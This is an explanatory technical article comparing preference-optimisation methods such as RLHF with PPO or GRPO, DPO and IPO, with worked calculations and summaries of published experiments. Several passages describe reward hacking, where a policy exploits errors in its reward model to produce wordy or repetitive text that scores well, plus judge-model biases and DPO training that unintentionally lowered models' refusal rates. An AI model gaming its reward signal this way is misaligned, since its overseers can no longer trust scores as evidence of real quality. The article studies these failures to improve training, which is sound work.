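# Preference-optimisation methods for language models compared under limited data and labelling budgets

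## Learning from comparisons: labels, training objectives and written principles

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of several responses is better. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supply the judgements. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Other names now in use include direct preference optimisation (DPO), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and Constitutional AI. These names do not refer to alternatives of one kind, so they are little help to a team that has to choose a method with only a few thousand examples or a few thousand dollars. People outside the team may also want to know whether the finished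 model is held to any written standard that others can check.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to explain why a stage of imitation, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes first. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with one good response, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally skips the prompt tokens so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

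Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that having people write good responses as demonstrations is slow and expensive, and that for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness there may be no single correct response to write. Demonstrations also contain no bad examples, so they don't indicate what the model should avoid.

Comparisons ease both problems, because judging two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Most readers could pick a favourite in seconds, but far fewer could write a better poem.

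The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A pair is quick to produce, but its label holds at most one bit of information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The participant preferred the longer answer, but the label does not show whether the name or the caution decided it. Both responses in a pair may be wrong, as Lambert notes, but the label still carries information if one is less wrong than the other.

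### Turning comparisons into a score

Most methods interpret these labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of judgements will favour A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so preference pairs determine only the differences between scores.

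A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. With the scores above, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training changes the scores much more in the second case, because the label contradicts the reward model's current ordering.

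The formula assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale, but real labellers do not. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and the labellers chose independently, each would pick the generally favoured response with a probability of about 0.84, so roughly one label in six would go against the majority view. The reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and about 70% of the choices of new labellers. That small drop is reassuring, but labeller disagreement of this size is much harder to average out in a small dataset than in a large one.

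### The classic pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used these pieces to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and later work used their three steps as a template.

1. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting pairs.
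3. The SFT model then wrote its own responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. This step used no new human labels.

In step 2, a ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, but these pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases) in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training prevented the overfitting. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are presumably much less useful than 36 pairs from separate prompts, so the number of pairs can overstate a dataset's value.

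In step 3 the model in training is called the policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy does not simply maximise the score. It maximises, on average over its own responses,

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from it. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. The log of this probability ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why the penalty is often called the "KL penalty".

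The penalty is used because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to the kinds of response that labellers saw. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues describe the typical result, known as reward hacking, as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people rate poorly. High accuracy on held-out pairs does not rule this out, because the policy may start producing kinds of response that appear in none of the pairs.

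Two algorithms are common for step 3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, caps how much each update can gain from changing a response's probability. It also trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward at each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO therefore runs three models (policy, reference model and reward model), one fewer than PPO.

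Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Models trained with SFT alone ranked between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Training recipes have since grown much larger. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, starts from about a million demonstrations, most of them written by other models.

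### On-policy and off-policy data

The responses in step 3 are on-policy data because the policy itself generates them. Responses from another model, a person or an earlier version of the policy are off-policy. Preference pairs downloaded from the internet are off-policy for nearly every model trained on them.

A comparison can correct only the habits that show up in its responses. If the policy would never have written anything like the rejected response, learning to avoid it may change little. Lambert considers on-policy data important for effective training, but he adds that people use the term loosely for preference pairs. It often means only that the responses come from the same family of models, or that the policy contributed some of them to a larger pool, as in Tülu 3. However, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen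 model wrote every chosen response and a Qwen model about a fiftieth of that size wrote every rejected one. Their results support a rival idea, that the contrast between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

On-policy labels are difficult to keep current on a small budget because each round of training changes the policy, making earlier comparisons less representative of its current responses. A reward model can score new responses without additional labels, but its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data used to train the reward model.

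### What the method names leave open

Training a model on preferences involves three decisions: who or what labels the pairs, which objective turns the labels into changes in the policy, and whether the labeller follows written principles. The name of each familiar method specifies only some of these.

| Name | Who labels | What trains the policy | Written text behind the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
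| Classic pipeline (RLHF) | People | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Instructions to labellers |
| DPO | Left open | A loss computed directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model | Left open |
| RLAIF | A language model | Reinforcement learning | Optional |
| Constitutional AI | A language model | Reinforcement learning in the original version; DPO is possible | A constitution, the list of principles that the labelling model applies |

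People confuse Constitutional AI with RLAIF partly because the AI company Anthropic introduced both the method and the term RLAIF in the same 2022 paper. Lambert recalls that readers were unsure how the two related. He treats Constitutional AI as the early example from which the wider practice of AI feedback grew.

Constitutional AI does not require reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues state that its AI-generated labels can either train a reward model or optimise the policy directly. A team could write a constitution, have a language model compare pairs of responses under it, and pass the labelled pairs to DPO, whose loss does not depend on the source of the labels. Most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives, such as UltraFeedback, already contain labels from a language model. A comparison of "DPO against RLAIF" may therefore involve different labellers, different objectives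 or both, and readers need to know which to interpret the result.

Human labelling also uses written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions that set different priorities for training and evaluation. Contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. With a constitution, the labelling model receives the principle along with each pair, so an outsider who has the text, the pairs and the same model can at least repeat the comparison.

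### Win rates and the biases of judge models

Most evidence about these methods is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats a fixed alternative. The win rate depends on the alternative. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Human evaluators are slow and costly, so researchers now usually use a judge model, a language model that reads the prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Judge models have known biases, including position bias, where the verdict can depend on which response comes first. The standard judge prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, includes instructions to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions are a weak remedy. Asking twice, with the order reversed the second time, works better against position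 bias.

Length bias is harder to deal with. Judge models tend to favour longer responses, and preference training tends to make responses longer, so a win rate can rise with no gain in substance. Two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now apply a statistical correction for length. Lambert observes that many human users also like longer answers, but he reports that preference training has often produced big gains on AlpacaEval without matching gains on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous responses.

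Judge models also favour their own output over that of other models. This is a particular problem in work on AI feedback, where the same model may label the training pairs and later grade the result. A high win rate then shows that the policy has learned to produce output that the judge rates highly, which may or may not be better output.

Scores also vary between runs of the same evaluation. The Olmo 3 team ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 1.24 points on its version of AlpacaEval. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.75 points for the difference between two models each run once, so a two-point lead from single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

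### Few examples, little money, little computing power

The remedy for limited resources depends on which resource is scarce. A hospital that wants a model for a rare disease may have few realistic prompts and few doctors able to judge the answers. More money would help only slowly, and a judge model without knowledge of the disease would produce many labels of doubtful quality. A start-up building a general assistant has plenty of prompts but cannot afford human labels. AI feedback suits the start-up much better, because a label from a language model costs a small fraction of one from a person.

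A method that needs less computing power can need more labels. Reinforcement learning has to generate new responses throughout training and run several models at once, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Yet Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model can be the better choice when the priority is to learn as much as possible from each label. A team with spare processors and few labels might reasonably choose differently from a team with many labels and few processors. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few runs, so a method that works at the first attempt may need less in total than one that uses less per run.

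## Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs, without the classic pipeline's reward model. Their method, DPO, needs no sampling during training and runs on much the same software as SFT, which made preference training practical for small teams. However, it learns only from the responses in the dataset, which can be a serious limitation when the dataset is small.

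### How the reward model drops out

DPO starts from the quantity that the policy maximises in the classic pipeline, averaged over its own responses:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of log π(y | x) − log [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)]. The product in the second bracket is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that it need not add up to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore

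π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

Developers can't apply this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

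r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the labels that contains no reward model and no Z. The last step is to put the policy in training in place of the unknown π* and to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

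−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

This is the loss that trains a reward model, except that a response's score is β times the log of its probability ratio. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is strong when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and weak when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate.

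In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### One pair in numbers

In this example, β = 0.1 and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The margin in the table is the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's.

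| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | −38 | −41 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Policy B | −43 | −48 | 7 | 0.40 |

Policy A is the expected result of training. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected response has lost 3, so the margin is 5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

Under policy B, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 3 and that of the rejected response by 10, so the margin is 7 and the loss is about 0.40. Policy B is the better model by DPO's measure, although it is about 20 times less likely than the reference model to produce the response that the labeller preferred. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

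### Likelihood displacement

A policy's probabilities add up to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

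Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and answers of a single token. The model had to agree or disagree with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer one answer to another. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the main gainers. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted probability towards "Maybe", "No" and "Never". (These figures are averages over ten prompts.)

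Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. When each response is a single token, a DPO step favours tokens whose internal vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This subtraction largely cancels what the two tokens have in common. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, so the tokens that gain most need not resemble "No".

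For longer responses, the team derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's hidden states. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, and ranking the subsets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement. Training on the low-scoring subsets made the chosen responses more probable, as intended. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

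Similarity may not fully explain displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. A response that labellers prefer 60% of the time should therefore become less probable if the policy implies an 80% chance of winning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also affects chosen responses in a test set, not only those in the training data.

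The practical danger is clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two responses per prompt from each model and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so these pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

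Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering this heavily discards at least 85% of the labels a team has paid for. A team could instead compute the scores before labelling, treating each response in turn as the preferred one, and send only clearly different pairs to the labellers. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

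### What a small dataset leaves open

Displacement can occur with any number of pairs, but small datasets add another problem because they usually hold only one label for each pair. Suppose 73% of people would prefer response A to response B. With β = 0.1, the policy reproduces that figure at a margin of 10, because σ(1) is about 0.73. If the dataset contained a hundred labels for the pair, the 27 favouring B would keep the margin near 10. With a single label favouring A, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which is about 0.31 at a margin of 10 and 0.05 at a margin of 30. If the single label came from someone who preferred B, training would push the policy just as strongly towards B.

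In this situation β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model. With a larger β, the policy reaches a given loss at a smaller margin, but no finite margin minimises the loss. In practice, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the influence of other pairs limit the drift. (IPO and some other variants change the loss to deal with this.) Stopping early therefore matters. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO got worse with longer training on a summarisation task. The paper compares DPO after 100,000 training samples with PPO after 300,000.

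A reward model can become overconfident in the same way, since it minimises the same loss as DPO. But its scores affect the policy only through reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty applies to the responses the policy generates, whereas DPO computes its probability ratios only for responses in the dataset.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show the consequence with an example small enough to solve by hand. It has one prompt, three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2.

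| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy that PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 probabilities a and b, and the reference model gives both the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, however small a is. A policy that gives response 1 a probability of 0.1 and response 3 a probability of 0.9 therefore minimises the DPO loss, even though no labeller ever saw response 3. PPO cannot reach this policy because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which is finite, and the reference probability of response 3 is zero.

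This result is consistent with the derivation of DPO, which gives the same optimum as reinforcement learning when the labels determine the reward of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Here the labels compare only one pair among three responses, so they do not determine all the rewards, and many policies fit the data equally well.

The example also depends heavily on the reference model giving response 3 a probability of zero, whereas real language models give every response at least a tiny probability. If that probability were 0.001 and the reward model scored response 3 above response 1 by 0.84 points, PPO with β = 0.1 would reach the same bad policy. The single preference pair does not rule out such a score.

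Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds exact optima within the range of both models. This holds however few preference pairs there are and whatever they cover. A separate reward model therefore offers no guarantee on responses outside the data. Any advantage it has must come from how it generalises and from what training does in practice.

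Xu and colleagues found a practical difference between DPO and PPO in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where small neural networks learned from a limited set of pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some such responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from learning to produce them.

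### Using the same labels on new prompts

For a team with few labels, the main attraction of the classic pipeline is that its reinforcement learning step needs only unlabelled prompts, which are often free. A company with 3,000 labelled pairs and 100,000 logged user questions can use all the questions in reinforcement learning, whereas DPO on its own can use only the labelled pairs.

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter policies on 20,000 prompts from different sources and tested them on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's own training set, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse on mathematics prompts than on its own training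 prompts. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mixture did not improve average performance across all their tests.

New prompts helped when they closely matched the task and a strong reward model scored the answers. Both strong reward models in this experiment were trained on at least 60,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 3,000 pairs would probably generalise less well to new prompts, so the 100,000 logged questions may be much less useful than one would expect from so many prompts.

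### The 2024 comparisons

The two best-known comparisons of DPO and PPO are from 2024 and mostly use Llama 2 and its relatives, which are now far behind the state of the art. The comparisons are still useful because they held much of the set-up constant.

Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and DPO on two human preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, which has 170,000 comparisons of assistant responses, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with ties in the rest. On SafeRLHF, which has more than 30,000 entries, the PPO model's responses were safe 99.5% of the time and the DPO model's 95.8%. The PPO model's responses were also more helpful, scoring +1.69 against −2.86 on a scale where the dataset creators' own model scores zero.

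DPO's results on SafeRLHF depended heavily on how the model and data were prepared. Applied directly to a general instruction-following model, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4%. SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs with two safe responses as well gave the 95.8%, but helpfulness fell from +2.46 to −2.86. The headline comparison with PPO uses this last model. Even so, DPO needed all three steps to approach the safety rate that PPO reached from the original model.

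The gap was widest in programming. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it producing meaningless code. The result shows how badly DPO can fail on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. But PPO's reward came from running the model's programs against test cases, so the result has little bearing on how well a reward model learns from scarce human labels.

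Ivison and colleagues used the same preference pairs for both methods, taking up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through SFT. Before this training, it averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
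| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better in coding and 1.3 points better in reasoning, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better in safety on average, but almost all of that gain came from Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced safety sharply and PPO reduced it less. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind DPO in safety.

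These differences are small compared with those between datasets. Moving from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback improved DPO by 3.2 points, more than twice the largest gain from PPO. The differences between methods are also close to the noise between runs, since the UltraFeedback set-up for PPO appears twice in the paper, with scores of 62.2 and 61.7. PPO's consistent advantage across five datasets is better evidence for it than the result on any one dataset.

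### Fresh responses explain much of the gap

Unlike DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model and learns from responses that the current policy has just generated. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated these two differences by training DPO on newly generated responses as well.

Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, an existing public reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In online DPO, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. In semi-online DPO, the copy of the model that wrote the responses was updated only every few steps. GRPO was the comparison method. The reward model was the same throughout, and the instruction-following runs used only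 1,000 prompts.

| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Both columns are corrected for response length. They differ by more than 20 points for the best models, so the absolute numbers mean little, but offline DPO scored far below the methods that used fresh responses under both judges. The pattern was the same on Math500, a mathematics benchmark where a program checks the answers. The starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7%, and all the online and semi-online methods between 57% and 59%. In the mathematics runs, semi-online DPO kept up with the online methods even when the model generating the responses was updated only every 100 steps.

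Offline DPO fell behind here even though its pairs came from the model it was about to train, and those pairs became outdated as the policy changed. DPO's loss is evidently not the main obstacle, since the same loss with fresh pairs did at least as well as GRPO. Xu and colleagues saw a weaker form of this in 2024. After four rounds of new responses, each labelled by a reward model, DPO matched PPO's safety rate but remained much less helpful.

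The finding is harder to apply on a small budget, because no human team can label fresh responses at every training step. Lanchantin and colleagues could train on 1,000 prompts because another group had already trained a strong reward model on preference data. Their results show how to use an existing reward model well, but not whether a team with 2,000 preference pairs of its own should train one.

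### Does a reward model learn more from each label?

Methods that train a reward model and sample fresh responses repeatedly outperform direct preference optimisation, even though they have no more information to learn from. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model learns only from the preference pairs, so passing the data through it can only lose information, and sampling from the policy adds none. They tested several explanations on a summarisation task and found most support for one based on judging being easier than writing. The rule that separates good summaries from bad ones may be simpler than the policy that writes good summaries, and so take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then does the harder work of finding a policy that satisfies the rule, using computing power instead of more labels.

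Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a mathematical case in which this happens. Each response in their model task consists of two tokens, each with d numerical features. Only k of the first token's features affect the reward, and k is much smaller than d. With n preference pairs, a reward model's error can fall to the order of k log d / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of the order of d / n.

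With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, k log d is about 345, so DPO's error would be roughly three times as large if the unknown constants in the two formulas were equal. A 5% share is realistic because Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that between 4.2% and 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model.

DPO does worse because a language model generates one token at a time. A reward model scores the finished response and needs only the few features that the reward depends on. A policy's choice of first token must account for what is likely to follow, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. The quantity that DPO must learn for the first token therefore involves many features even when the reward involves few.

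The theorem rests on strong assumptions, and the one about sample size makes it hard to apply when data is limited. DPO's minimum error is proved only when n is at least of the order of d², which for 1,000 features means about a million pairs. The reward model's advantage also requires an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally very slow. A faster estimator has a guaranteed error of the order of √(k log d / n). With a million pairs that is about 0.019, compared with about 0.001 for DPO's guarantee. The proof also assumes that the second token's weights are known, and it does not extend to responses of three or more tokens.

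Shi and colleagues also tested small datasets directly in the same paper. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both overall-quality and safety labels. These dataset sizes are realistic for a small team, but the model is tiny by current standards, and the experiment compared the two sets of scores rather than finished policies.

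A poor reward model can reverse the result. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning when the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model cannot represent the true reward. In the opposite case, with a good reward model and a limited policy, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. They found the same pattern in experiments that froze parts of one model or the other, and they suggest that a weak reward model, built on GPT-2, may explain one of the early results in which DPO beat PPO. Too few labels can also leave a reward model weak. A small dataset can therefore favour either method, because a reward model may learn more from each pair, but reinforcement learning will exploit the reward model's errors.

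### Memory, tuning and computing time

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. The reference model's log-probabilities for a fixed dataset never change, so a team can compute them once, store them, and then train with only the policy in memory. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, this halves peak memory.

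The difference in training time is larger. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, DPO on about 60,000 pairs took 9 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO took three days on 256 Google TPU chips, after about 10 hours for the reward model. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating more of them at once cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so the shorter run lost most of PPO's advantage.

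PPO is also more likely to fail. Xu and colleagues tested it with and without their adjustments on introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. The model solved 38.6% of the problems after SFT but only 18.0% after basic PPO. Normalising the reward signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, a much larger batch size raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A team without the time to find such settings could end up with a worse model than it started with. DPO has fewer settings to get wrong, though Lambert notes that early users took several months to discover that it works best with unusually low learning rates.

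Lambert thinks reinforcement learning gives slightly better results, but still advises most practitioners to start with DPO on pairs labelled by a language model. His advice seems right for a few thousand pairs. If training time grows in proportion to the data, DPO on 5,000 pairs would take under an hour on the hardware that Ivison and colleagues used, so a team could try many filters, learning rates and stopping points in the time one PPO run takes. In their experiments, better pairs also improved results more than PPO did.

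Where a good public reward model already covers the task, semi-online DPO is a strong alternative because it adds fresh responses without new human labels. It needs a lot of compute, though. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 Nvidia H200 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. It would also be of little use in the hospital's rare-disease case, because a public reward model would probably score responses about that disease as poorly as a general judge model does.

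## Variants of direct preference optimisation and whether the choice matters

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of alternatives to the DPO loss. Most still train the policy directly on labelled responses but change one part of the formula to fix a particular fault. Four of the best known are identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). Some also change what data a team must collect or how much memory training takes, which can decide the choice on a small budget even if the finished models are equally good.

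The pair used earlier to explain DPO also helps to compare the other losses. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Policy A changes these to −38 and −41, a margin of 5. Policy B changes them to −43 and −48, a margin of 7, so it has a lower DPO loss even though it is the worse policy.

### IPO: a target for the margin

IPO addresses DPO's tendency to keep widening the margin when all the labels for a pair agree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits such labels perfectly only when the gap between the two scores is infinite. Small samples make unanimous labels common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the optimal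 policy under DPO then never produces the other response.

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

(margin − 1/(2β))²

(Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ instead of β and multiply the whole expression by τ, which does not change the best margin.) With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is zero for policy A and (7 − 5)² = 4 for policy B. Further training would reduce policy B's margin. A larger β sets a smaller target, such as 0.5 for β = 1. If there are only two possible responses and the reference model assigns them equal probability, a margin of 5 gives the better one a probability of 99.3%, and a margin of 0.5 gives it 62%.

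Conflicting labels reduce the best margin further. If 73% of the labels for a pair favour one response and 27% the other, the average loss is lowest at a margin of (0.73 − 0.27) × 5, or 2.3. IPO limits the damage from a mistaken label but cannot detect it, so a single mistaken label still moves the policy towards a margin of 5 in the wrong direction.

IPO uses the same pairs and reference model as DPO, so it needs no more labels or memory. It does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss still depends only on the margin. A policy with log-probabilities of −43 and −46 also has a margin of 5 and a loss of zero, even though the chosen response has become less likely.

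A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss with a pair still in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −48 and the rejected one −40. A target margin of 5 reduces the gap from 8 to 3, so the policy is still about 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

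The original evidence for IPO comes from problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one of them, the dataset compared each pair of three responses once. DPO gave all the probability to the overall winner at every value of β that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

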